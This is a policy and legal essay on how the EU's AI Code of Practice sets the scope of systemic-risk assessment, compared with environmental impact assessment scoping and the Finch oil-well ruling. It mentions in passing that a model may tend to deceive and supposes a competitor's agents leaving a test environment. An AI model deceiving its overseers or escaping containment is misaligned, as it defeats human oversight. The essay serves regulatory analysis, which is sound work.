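A provider can reduce its assessment work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It makes this comparison separately for each risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it raises no materially different risk scenario,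 scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and has no known feature likely to increase the risk materially.

For a risk that qualifies, the provider doesn't need external evaluators. It still has to identify risks first, because otherwise it cannot know whether the new model raises a different scenario. The weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment.

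### An invented model for companion chat

Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model that remembers earlier conversations and can create and edit images. Its largest customer will be a companion app where eight million people in the EU chat daily with an artificial friend or partner. The company, the app and the results below are invented.

The company adds two candidates to the four specified systemic risks on its list: harm to public mental health and non-consensual intimate images (sexual images of real people made or shared without their agreement). Both are examples in Appendix 1.1. The last column of the table shows where the company decides by its own judgement.

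| Step | The four specified risks | Public mental health | Intimate images | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the list (2.1) | Included automatically | Listed | Listed | How widely to search, and how to word each candidate |
| Analyse nature and sources (2.1) | Already specified | Long memory, persuasive conversation, millions of users | Image editing, safeguards that users might remove | Which sources matter and how much |
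| Apply the three tests (2.1) | Exempt | Passes | Fails the first test | Whether the harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significant and able to spread |
| Write scenarios (2.2) | For CBRN, a beginner seeks help with a toxin | A lonely user gradually stops seeing friends | None | How many scenarios, and in what detail |
| Evaluate the model (3.2) | Tests of biology, hacking, autonomy and persuasion | Simulated conversations over many sessions | None | Which tests are good enough |
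| Model and estimate (3.3, 3.4) | A probability and severity for each | "Moderate" | None | Which pathways to trace, and how to express the result |
| Set the criteria (4.1) | Capability tiers | A maximum share of trial users with signs of dependence | None | Where the limits lie, and whether tiers suit the risk |
| Judge acceptability (4.1, 4.2) | Acceptable | Acceptable once the app limits session length | Not judged | How large a safety margin to use, and whether to release |

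The company rejected the images on the ground that older and smaller models could already make them. A critic could answer that the drafters probably wouldn't have named these images in Appendix 1.1 if that argument always succeeded. The new model might also produce a convincing fake from a single photograph, which would make the harm more dependent on advanced capabilities than the company admits. But Appendix 1.1 only gives examples for the first list, and being on that list doesn't make a risk systemic. Under a recital, signatories are to resolve doubts in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the legal definition, which could support either answer. Other EU laws may still apply to the images even if the company leaves them out of this assessment.

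Mental health could have failed the same test if the company had argued that people also grow attached to much simpler chatbots. Instead, the company decided that months of memory and skilful conversation made this model such an absorbing companion, and that these were advanced capabilities. Another company with the same model could reasonably have decided otherwise.

The wording of the candidate risk also mattered, because "harm to public mental health" covers the app's whole audience, while "self-harm among users under 16" would have covered a small part of it and might have looked too limited to affect the EU market. The company could also have treated emotional dependence as a form of harmful manipulation, which it had to assess anyway. But the definition of harmful manipulation concerns strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, so the company's persuasion tests might never have measured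 whether users were lonelier after six months.

The company also has an earlier model that completed the full assessment. The new model scores no higher in biology, and nothing else about it suggests a greater CBRN risk, so the company treats it as similarly safe for CBRN and does not use external evaluators for that risk. It cannot do the same for mental health, because the earlier model had no long-term memory or companion app, which makes the new scenario materially different.

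### Whether the provider must explain what it left out

The AI Office may want to know why the company left out the images. Measure 7.3 sets out what the Model Report must contain about risk identification, but its wording can be read either way on whether the report must include that reason.

The narrower reading is that the provider need only describe its process. Point (1)(a) calls for "a description of their systemic risk identification process" for risks of the five types, and does not mention rejected candidates. The Code explicitly calls for justifications elsewhere, for instance of why a provider considers its risks acceptable or why it used no external evaluator, and could have done so here.

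The broader reading relies on the sentence that introduces that point. The report must contain the results of identification and "any information relevant to understanding them". The description of the process is only one item of that information, because under the glossary "including" introduces a minimum rather than a complete list. The rejection of a serious candidate is arguably one of the results, and the AI Office could hardly understand the rejection without a reason.

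The narrower reading fits the text better, at least as a rule for every candidate. A provider may have dozens of candidates on its first list, and a duty to justify rejecting each one would be a large duty to infer from the word "including". The broader reading is stronger for a candidate like the images, because the Code names them and they are closely connected to what the model can do.

METR's template contains both approaches. The hypothetical company promises to publish the risks it considered, with "reasons for including or excluding them", in its model cards, the documents released alongside its models. But where METR lists what the Code requires in a Model Report, it asks only for a description of the assessment process. A company that adopted the whole template would therefore explain its exclusions because it had promised to in its own framework.

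Measure 10.1 partly fills the gap. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give them to the AI Office on request, and the decision to leave out a named example would probably be one of them. But if the invented company's report described a careful search and three legal tests without mentioning the images, an official would have to notice the omission before asking about it.

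The public would probably learn even less. CSET pointed out that signatories have to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions. Those summaries need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so they might not mention a risk that the provider rejected at the start.

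## Who chose the four specified risks, and what was left off the list?

The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three working groups on systemic risk wrote the list of four specified risks. A provider cannot exclude these risks from its assessment, so the nine decided part of every signatory's assessment in advance. Matthias Samwald led the group on identifying and assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on governance.

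According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. The Office also wanted a mix of genders and countries.

A consultation held before the drafting brought in 427 submissions, and the first and second drafts drew another 354 and 336. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) puts the number of participants at around 1,000. They came from AI companies, universities, civil society and national governments. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone else. In late 2024 the chairs presented their work to national experts from the 27 Member States and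 to a working group of the European Parliament, but neither group voted on the text.

The schedule was tight. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs published the second one three weeks after that deadline.

### What recital 110 names

The chairs had a starting point in recital 110 of the AI Act. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps people interpret it, but imposes no duty by itself. A set of questions and answers on the Act, carried by IEU Monitoring (2024), cites this recital for four examples of systemic risk: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, harmful discrimination at scale, and disinformation at scale. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that the recital also mentions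 harm to privacy.

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces the recital almost entirely to the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries wrote for developers of advanced AI. Caroli advised on the AI Act in the European Parliament, so she was in a position to know. The Hiroshima code covers bias, discrimination, privacy and disinformation as well as more dramatic dangers.

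The recital mentions discrimination and privacy, but the four specified risks leave them out and cover disinformation only where it amounts to manipulation. The chairs were free to depart from the recital. Article 56 of the Act calls for the Code to identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks and to take international approaches into account, but it does not require the drafters to adopt an existing list.

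### From six compulsory risks to four

The chairs began with six compulsory risks in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They cut these to five a month later in the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and to four in the third draft.

| Version | Compulsory | Other risks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, such as major accidents, privacy infringements and surveillance | The chairs ask how to treat child sexual abuse material and intimate images |
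| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories "commit to considering" a list that includes privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, intimate images and human agency | Automated AI research becomes part of loss of oversight; disinformation is no longer named |
| March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | A list "for potential consideration", including privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images and the environment | Discrimination moves to this list; surveillance and human agency disappear from it |
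| July 2025 | The same four | Five types of risk, with examples that signatories "will draw upon" | Public mental health and concentration of power join the examples |

Automated AI research no longer has a separate entry, but it is still in the Code. In November the chairs worried that models doing AI research could greatly speed up development, with unpredictable results. The final text covers the subject under loss of control and includes the capability to automate research among the sources of risk that signatories must consider.

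The merger still narrowed the subject, because the November wording would have covered the speed of research even where humans kept control. A company whose models did most of its research under firm human direction could move extremely fast without losing control of them.

The definition of manipulation also narrowed. The November entry included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". That would have covered a chatbot that gave millions of pupils the same simplified account of a war, even if nobody meant to mislead them. The final definition requires strategic distortion, so this case could now be covered only through the open identification process.

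Discrimination is the only one of the original six risks that the chairs removed from the compulsory list altogether, and they had done so by March. In comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) asked them to broaden the entry, drop the qualifier "large-scale" and weigh the probability of each risk more explicitly. CDT thought the chairs were giving theoretical dangers too much weight because those dangers could be catastrophic. The chairs kept the qualifier in their December definition, which covered, for example, a model that was widely used in automated decisions and led to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. The definition excluded intentional misuse.

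Child sexual abuse material and intimate images were not compulsory in any version. The chairs left them as an open question in November and put them on the list for consideration in December. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* found it unclear how a commitment to "consider" something as a systemic risk would differ in practice from a commitment to "treat" it as one. The March draft weakened the wording further, replacing the commitment with "potential consideration".

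### The dispute over the third draft

In notes on the March draft, the chairs gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, though they still called those risks serious. They named the AI Act's rules on AI systems (the finished products built on models), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the EU's two laws on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

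The chairs also defended keeping a second list, commenting in the draft published by the European Commission that the Code should not lock in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" while so much was uncertain. The critics thought the chairs had just locked in too small a set.

Sixteen organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Among them were CDT's European branch, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, they objected that the Code now treated fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images as voluntary matters. They warned that, as a result, external evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had selected, and a provider could refuse to tell its business customers about the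 others.

"Optional" fairly described the likely outcome but slightly overstated the rule. CDT itself wrote that a provider had to consider the listed risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, then select for full assessment only those specific to high-impact capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues supported the word with a passage from the chairs' notes that was actually about systemic risk tiers, which the draft made optional for risks outside the four. CDT also wrote that the draft omitted environmental risk, although that risk was on the second list.

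These errors do not refute the complaint. The provider would decide whether a risk passed the test, and would have no further work to do on any risk it decided had failed. CDT thought this gave companies a strong incentive not to look for risks.

The letter's signatories also attacked a more practical defence, quoting the chairs' explainer, which said the Code should make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited there set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. If the chairs relied on what companies already assessed, their list would omit the risks those companies ignored.

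The December draft had the same weakness in a milder form. It listed "established practice" among the considerations for choosing risks, meaning that somebody had shown how to assess at least part of the risk. A risk could also carry more weight if the major international frameworks recognised it and a model provider could assess it. The chairs removed these practical considerations in March because they might change over time or depend on the company, but the considerations had presumably already shaped the list.

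The critics also pointed out that Bengio, one of the chairs, edited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review in which biased outputs, privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images appear as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. This is less contradictory than they suggested, because the review covered the risks of general-purpose AI broadly, whereas the chairs had to apply a legal definition that excludes some of them. But the chairs could not claim to be unaware of the evidence.

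### The case for an even shorter list

Some on the providers' side thought four risks were still too many. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the chairs to take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list and merely encourage providers to consider it.

The paper argued that manipulation fails the chairs' own test because it is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and depends heavily on how somebody builds the model into a product. The same model might be harmless in a spreadsheet and manipulative in an app that tries to keep lonely users talking. That makes the risk hard to measure in the model alone. Article 5 of the Act also already bans certain manipulative techniques in AI systems.

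This is a reasonable description of manipulation, but it would apply to other risks too. How much a model helps a hacker also depends on the tools and safeguards around it. Under the Code, signatories must account for this by considering the products a model may become part of, a step the paper proposed making optional.

The paper also recommended that the chairs make external evaluation voluntary, because there were few qualified evaluators and the science was still immature. The chairs rejected both proposals. Assessing harmful manipulation stayed compulsory, and the final Code requires external evaluation in most cases.

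Civil society groups suspected that pressure from companies and governments had led to the shorter list. The signatories of the open letter feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to minimise the Code so that more companies would sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues described a workshop in March 2025 at which a participant said that AI companies should be asked to do less so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The companies did not get everything they asked for, since the campaign against listing harmful manipulation failed, but the pressure may still have affected the decision on discrimination.

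### What Article 3(65) supports

Both sides said the Act's definition of systemic risk supported them. The definition covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their harmful effects.

The critics argued that wide reach could be enough to make a risk systemic. A model used by a hundred million people would then pose a systemic risk of discrimination even if a much weaker model had the same biases, because so many decisions pass through it. The definition's wording does not support this, because its "or" joins two ways in which an impact can be significant, and the link to high-impact capabilities comes before both. The CDT letter's quotation of the definition starts at the word "significant", after the condition in dispute.

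They had better arguments from the rest of the Act. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on several criteria, including its number of users. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that apparently fell below the compute threshold. It would be odd for the Commission to designate a model largely because millions of people used it, and then for the provider to disregard any harm caused by such wide use. CDT added that providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a case of mass discrimination without ever having been required to assess that risk.

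These provisions show that Parliament and the Council cared about fundamental rights and about reach. They can influence how strictly to read the words "specific to", but those words still apply.

Much then depends on what "specific to" means. If a systemic risk must be one that only the most advanced models can cause, discrimination doesn't qualify, since small and old models discriminate too. Harmful manipulation would also have trouble qualifying, as the providers' paper noted, because people ran deceptive campaigns long before the latest models existed. The chairs kept manipulation, so they can hardly have applied this strict a test.

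A looser test would be whether advanced capabilities make the harm materially worse. Manipulation would pass easily, because a better model is more persuasive over a long conversation. Discrimination might pass too. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. The finding covers only one dialect and falls well short of showing illegal discrimination on a large scale, but it is the right kind of evidence for this test because the prejudice grew with model size.

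The chairs had put discrimination on the list in December, when specificity to high-impact capabilities was already the first consideration they named. Article 3(65) did not change between December and March. They may have removed discrimination because they had defined it as a risk from a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, rather than from its capabilities, but loss of control stayed on the list even though it also depends partly on propensities, such as a tendency to deceive.

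The definition is best read as allowing the chairs to remove discrimination from the list, but not requiring them to. They were right that a risk must be linked to advanced capabilities. But they had to judge from evidence whether discrimination has such a link, and they did not discuss that evidence in their notes on the March draft.

The negotiators who steered the Act through Parliament and the Council disagreed with the chairs. In a letter to Virkkunen published on 25 March 2025, they argued, according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, that systemic risks could result simply from the large-scale adoption of models. Their recollection is useful evidence of what they meant, but a court would start from the text that Parliament and the Council adopted, which a letter written the following year cannot amend.

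### Whether other laws fill the gap

The definition did not require the chairs to remove these risks, so their second reason matters more, and it holds only if other laws actually cover those risks.

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool on a general-purpose model to sort job applications, and the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply to the firm. The firm can test the tool on real applications and see who gets an interview, which the model's provider cannot do for every customer. The chairs' view is strongest in cases like this, because discrimination is often easiest to detect where somebody makes the decision.

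But the firm may be unable to correct the fault. As CDT reads the Act, the firm's duty to manage risks covers only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. If the prejudice comes from the model's training, the firm could add a filter or switch to another model, but it could not retrain the original. It also might not know the source of the prejudice, since the March draft required providers to document their measures for detecting bias in training data, but not to share that documentation with customers by default.

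CDT found similar gaps in the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and contains no duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The GDPR applies to personal data, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had said that whether the law covers a given model should be decided case by case.

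CDT was advocating a position, and it said less about ordinary equality law, which lets a rejected applicant sue regardless of what software the employer used. But a lawsuit comes after the harm. The December draft would have required every provider of a systemic-risk model to look for discrimination before release, which none of the laws the chairs named would do.

### What the final text conceded

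The chairs partly accommodated the critics in July. The final chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes fundamental rights one of five starting points for a signatory's own search for risks. The March draft had listed the disputed subjects only for "potential consideration", but the final chapter makes them examples that signatories "will draw upon".

The chairs also made smaller additions. To the sources of risk that a signatory must consider, they added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and they listed disregard for those rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values. They also added a reference to democratic processes and fundamental rights to the definition of harmful manipulation.

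However, discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and the test that had removed it, whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, became more prominent. The appendix to the March draft had listed this specificity as one of six considerations, and in July it became an "essential" characteristic. This may have been more a clarification than a change, because CDT's account of the March draft suggests that another provision already made specificity a condition of selection.

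A signatory must now start with a wider list of risks than under the March draft, but it can still list non-discrimination and then drop it on the grounds that older models discriminate too.

### Who can change the list

The nine chairs finished the Code in July 2025 and gave themselves no power to amend it. Under the preamble to the European Commission's third draft, the AI Office and the AI Board review the Code regularly, and the Office may encourage and facilitate updates as technology and society change. An update applies to a signatory only if that company signs it. If a future version named discrimination as a fifth specified risk, a provider could refuse to sign that version but would still have to satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

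In March the chairs recommended a full review of the Code every two years, and in July they called on the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. A two-year interval would put the first review in July 2027. That is a long time in this field, so they also proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. In March they had described such a case as an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. It is hard to see how an update could bind companies immediately if each of them had to sign it first, and the chairs did not explain this.

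The Commission can also influence the scope without changing the list. Signatories must interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. By explaining what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means, the Office could make it easier or harder for any risk outside the four to qualify for assessment. Guidance that adopted the looser reading would give discrimination a fair chance of being assessed. The chairs, however, asked the Commission to treat the duties as applying only to risks specific to the frontier, which favours the stricter reading.

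In December 2024, in a note in the European Commission's second draft of the Code, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. It reasoned that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, not only for those that sign a code. The Commission would then have written the list. The chairs kept it in the Code, and a provider that hasn't signed has no list of named risks that it must assess.

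The preamble to the third draft describes the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write to support EU law. A different committee may therefore eventually take over the drafting, and the argument over fundamental rights could start again there. CDT notes that Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own rules if a standard does not deal sufficiently with fundamental rights. CDT was perplexed that the Commission could reject a standard for this failing but accept a code with the same failing.

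### How a list in legislation would differ

Parliament and the Council themselves wrote the general list of subjects that an EIA must cover, in Article 3 of the Directive. They took about two years to agree on the 2014 revision of the Directive, and Member States had three more years to apply it. The chairs of the AI Code of Practice, without a vote, reduced the number of risks that providers must assess from six to four in about four months.

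The environmental list is also harder to avoid, because it applies to every project that needs an assessment, whether or not the developer signs anything. Removing a subject requires a majority in Parliament and the support of enough governments in the Council, with amendments and votes on the public record. By contrast, the AI Act's negotiators had to write to a commissioner to object to how others interpreted the law they had negotiated.

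Parliament and the Council had helped to create that situation by putting discrimination and privacy in a recital, which is not legally binding, and leaving a code of practice to name the systemic risks. If they had moved the contents of recital 110 into an article, every provider of a systemic-risk model would now have to assess discrimination, and only another law could remove that duty. But they would also need an amending act to correct any mistake they made in 2024 or to add a danger that became obvious two years later, whereas the AI Office can at least propose a new version of the Code and ask companies to sign it.

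## Who can reopen the scope once it has been set?

A competent authority can ask a developer for more information than its scoping opinion required, and a court can later hold that the report left out something the law demands. A provider under the Code can reopen its list of risks at any time, and sometimes must. The AI Office can question that list, but the procedure does not let it approve the list in advance.

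### What the authority can still ask for

A scoping opinion binds the developer more tightly than the authority that gave it. Article 5(3) of the European Union's EIA Directive requires the authority to seek supplementary information from the developer where necessary, with no exception for subjects its opinion left out. English law is more explicit in regulation 15(9), which allows an authority that has given a scoping opinion to require additional information once the developer submits its report, as the judge noted in the High Court's *Finch, R. (on the application of) v Surrey County Council* (2020).

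Suppose the authority for the thirty turbines agreed that existing maps were enough to assess the effects on water, because the ridge is dry. A villager then reads the finished report and tells the authority that a spring on the far slope, just below the planned access road, supplies six houses. The authority can now ask for a groundwater study. The Directive did not guarantee the villager a say in the scoping opinion, so this may be the first chance for someone with local knowledge to correct it.

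Any further information the authority requests from the developer must fall under Annex IV and be directly relevant to its conclusion on the significant effects. If two years of kite counts already allow a conclusion, the developer has good grounds for refusing a third. The authority can also investigate for itself, since the Directive's definition of an assessment includes the authority's "own supplementary examination". It could hire a hydrologist to examine the spring, presumably at its own expense.

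A developer can also reopen the scope by changing the project. In England, the report must follow the most recent scoping opinion only so far as the development remains materially the same. If the company switches to much taller turbines after the opinion, it can no longer rely on what the authority said about the shorter ones.

All of this lets the scope grow, but an authority may also be tempted to narrow it by accepting a report that covers less than it asked for.

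### The oil wells at Horse Hill

Horse Hill Developments wanted to expand an oil site near Horley to six wells and produce oil there for about 20 years. An assessment was compulsory because the site would yield more than 500 tonnes a day. According to the law firm Freshfields, the company itself requested a scoping opinion from Surrey County Council. The council replied that the report "should consider, in particular, the global warming potential of the oil and gas" from the wells, as quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024).

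The company's report covered only the greenhouse gases that would be released within the site boundary and omitted the emissions from burning the oil. *Finch succeeds in the Supreme Court overturning the Court of Appeal decision*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, puts the expected output at about 3.3 million tonnes of oil. Burning a tonne of crude emits roughly three tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the report left out about ten million tonnes.

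The council accepted the company's justification and granted permission in September 2019. Neither the public nor the council had any information about the combustion emissions before that decision.

Sarah Finch, a local resident, asked the courts to review the council's decision. Two judges refused her permission to bring the case, but a third allowed it to proceed. According to the High Court, her amended grounds were that the council had failed to assess the indirect emissions, ignored the UK's climate targets and relied on a wrong or unlawful reading of national planning policy. None of these grounds concerned the company's departure from the scoping opinion.

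She might have argued that this departure was unlawful, since English law requires a report to be "based on" the latest scoping opinion. But that phrase probably allows a report to differ from the opinion if it gives reasons, and the council could have responded by issuing a narrower opinion and starting again. No opinion could exclude the emissions if they were legally an effect of the project.

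### Why the judges disagreed

The High Court held that the emissions were outside the legal scope of the assessment, because motorists would burn fuel made at a separate refinery, not the crude oil from the site. The Court of Appeal upheld the result by two to one, but on the ground that each planning authority could judge for itself whether the link between the oil extraction and the emissions was close enough.

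All five UK Supreme Court judges rejected that approach in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council and others* (2024), according to the official summary of the case. That approach would have let one council include the emissions and another omit them for an identical well, and both would have been right. The judges thought the Directive could not sensibly mean this, but they split three to two on the correct interpretation.

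Lord Leggatt, for the majority, treated the question as one of causation. Everyone in the case agreed that the oil would inevitably be used as fuel and that an established method could estimate the emissions. On those facts, he thought the only reasonable answer was that extracting the oil would cause the emissions. The Directive covers indirect effects and sets no geographical limit, and greenhouse gases warm the climate wherever they are released.

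Refining did not break the causal chain, because it changed neither the basic nature of the oil nor its intended use. *Memorandum R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others*, by Finch's solicitors Leigh Day, highlights the further argument that, because coal needs no refining, it would be irrational to count the emissions from a coal mine but not those from an oil well.

The majority also rejected two reasons that may appeal to developers for leaving an effect out. The first is that the harm is beyond the developer's control. Lord Leggatt replied that the company had complete control over it, since without extraction there would be no combustion. The second is that a different regime will deal with the harm. The majority held that an authority must still identify and assess an effect that other controls might reduce, and that no control could have prevented the emissions in this case. National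 policy favouring domestic oil could count towards the decision on permission but could not narrow the preceding assessment.

Lord Sales, dissenting with Lord Richards, thought the natural meaning of "effects of the project" excluded emissions from a customer's use of the product. Local councils take many decisions under the Directive, whereas central government deals with a country's fuel consumption through national policy. He considered it constitutionally inappropriate for a council to act on its own views about such emissions, and thought requiring their assessment would be disproportionate.

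His argument about institutions is serious, because a county council has little influence over how much petrol the world burns. But the assessment only informs the council's decision. Surrey could have published the figure, explained that national policy favoured domestic oil, and still granted permission. The majority's reading is also closer to the text, which expressly includes indirect effects.

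The reach of that reading is less certain. Finch's barrister accepted in the High Court that if oil counted, so would steel that ends up in cars and aircraft. The Supreme Court did not go that far. Steel has many possible uses, and an authority might reasonably conclude that nobody could meaningfully estimate the eventual emissions. An authority can therefore still use some judgement where the facts are uncertain, but it cannot decide that a certain and measurable effect does not count as an effect.

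### Other rulings on what a report must cover

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on omissions from a developer's report in *Holohan v An Bord Pleanála* (2018), a case about a ring road in Kilkenny, Ireland. It held that the developer must expressly address the significant effects on every species identified in its report, and must give information on the main alternatives it studied, even those it rejected early on. The Court applied the EIA Directive as it stood before the 2014 amendments, but a report must still cover both subjects.

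The wind farm's developer therefore cannot list pine martens in a table of local wildlife and then omit a significant effect on them. It also cannot leave out a second site just because it dropped that site before the scoping opinion.

The *Finch* judgment binds no court in the EU, but in May 2025 the EFTA Court reached the same conclusion about the same Directive. The EFTA Court interprets the European Economic Area's shared rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A Norwegian appeal court had asked for its opinion in a dispute between the state and two environmental groups over three North Sea fields. The EFTA Court answered that emissions from burning the oil and gas are effects of the project under Article 3. Its opinion was advisory, but it makes *Finch* harder to dismiss as peculiar to Britain.

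### An effect can return to the scope and still get a thin assessment

After *Finch*, the UK government paused assessments for offshore oil and gas projects on 29 August 2024 while it wrote new guidance, published on 19 June 2025. *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (Tromans, David and Keating, 2025) explains how the guidance deals with the arguments developers were likely to try next. Tromans and Keating had made written submissions in *Finch* for the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog.

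Under the guidance, a developer must assess the combustion emissions even if it argues that its oil would merely replace someone else's. It may use substitution only to put those emissions in context, and must support it with credible evidence. The starting assumption is that buyers will burn everything the field produces. A developer can rebut this, for instance if some of the oil will become plastic, but must still present the full-combustion figure. It must also base its estimate on the highest production it expects.

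Under the government's baseline, none of these emissions would occur without the project. This baseline is simple and hard to manipulate, but it probably overstates the net effect. Lord Leggatt cited a United Nations report finding that each barrel left in the ground in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term. The same figures are also a problem for developers, because they imply that substitution is far from complete.

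The guidance largely leaves the choice of method to developers, provided they follow current and widely accepted principles. It discourages them from simply dividing a field's emissions by the world total, which would make any single project look trivial. Tromans and colleagues point out that a developer has no incentive to find a comparison that makes its emissions sound significant. Finch's victory meant that the report had to cover combustion emissions, but the developer still makes the first assessment of how significant they are.

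### What the AI Office receives, and when

An AI provider under the Code also writes the first account of its own risks. Suppose the company that supplied the companion app plans to release its next model on Monday 1 March 2027. It is writing its first safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and it takes all the time the Code allows.

| Date | What the company does | What the AI Office learns |
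|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Notifies the Commission that the model meets the compute threshold | That the model is coming |
| 15 February | Confirms its framework internally | Nothing yet |
| 22 February | Gives the AI Office access to the framework | How the company assesses risk in general, and where its tiers lie |
| 1 March | Releases the model and provides an interim report | A provisional account |
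| 22 March | Provides the full Model Report | How the company identified this model's risks, and with what result |

The Code of Practice requires a signatory to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Here the second deadline falls first, on 15 February. A company that notified the Commission early in training would have to confirm its framework months before release. After confirming the framework, the signatory has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to it.

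The Model Report is normally due by the day of release, but a signatory that provides an interim report can deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. In this example, the AI Office sees the general method a week before release and may not see the full account of risk identification until three weeks after release. If an official then notices that the company has ignored a serious risk, people will already be using the model.

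At each step the signatory gives notice or access, but the Code never requires approval before the next step. In its framework, the signatory must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input, including from governments, influences the decision to go ahead with a model. A signatory could comply by stating that no outside input influences the decision except independent evaluations.

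The early documents still have some use. An official who reads the framework on 22 February could see that the company has no method for judging harm to mental health and could ask why. But the company would be free to release the model on 1 March whatever the official thought of the answer.

### When a provider has to look again

Samwald and colleagues intended a signatory to identify risks more than once. Under Measure 1.2 it must carry out lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework, such as dates, amounts of computation or increases in the number of users. It must also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents.

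Depending on the results, the signatory then increases the "breadth and/or depth" of its assessment or repeats the full process, beginning with risk identification. It could broaden the assessment by adding a risk it had rejected, or deepen it by using more demanding tests for a risk already on the list. It need not redo any part that is still appropriate.

The invented company left out non-consensual intimate images because older models could already make them. Four months after release, it finds through monitoring that users are producing convincing videos of classmates from one photograph, which no older model could do. Its reason for excluding the risk no longer holds, so it should reconsider the exclusion. An authority with new evidence about bats would be in much the same position, but the company collects the evidence, interprets it and decides whether to reopen its own earlier judgement.

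Events outside a company can also force it to review its framework. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One example in the Code is a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model that suggests the signatory's own risks may be unacceptable. A company may therefore have to reconsider its methods because a competitor's agents left a test environment, even if its own agents never have.

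### How the Commission can question a provider's list

The AI Office can first influence the provider's list of risks while the provider is still compiling it. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account information that the Office and the Scientific Panel publish or send them directly, as well as information from other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If the Office published evidence in January that companion chatbots were making users more isolated, the company would have to consider it when compiling its list for a March release, though it could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

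The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers. Article 91 lets it request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance with Article 55, which covers systemic risks in general. The Commission could therefore ask why a company rejected a risk that the Code gives only as an example. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

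If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. This is the closest equivalent to an environmental authority's own supplementary examination. The Commission could test for a harm that the provider had left out, without first persuading the provider to add it.

The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also start this process. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Alerts are not limited to the four specified risks, so the panel could raise discrimination or dependence on chatbots. But it needs evidence about a particular model, not just a general worry that the Code's list is too short.

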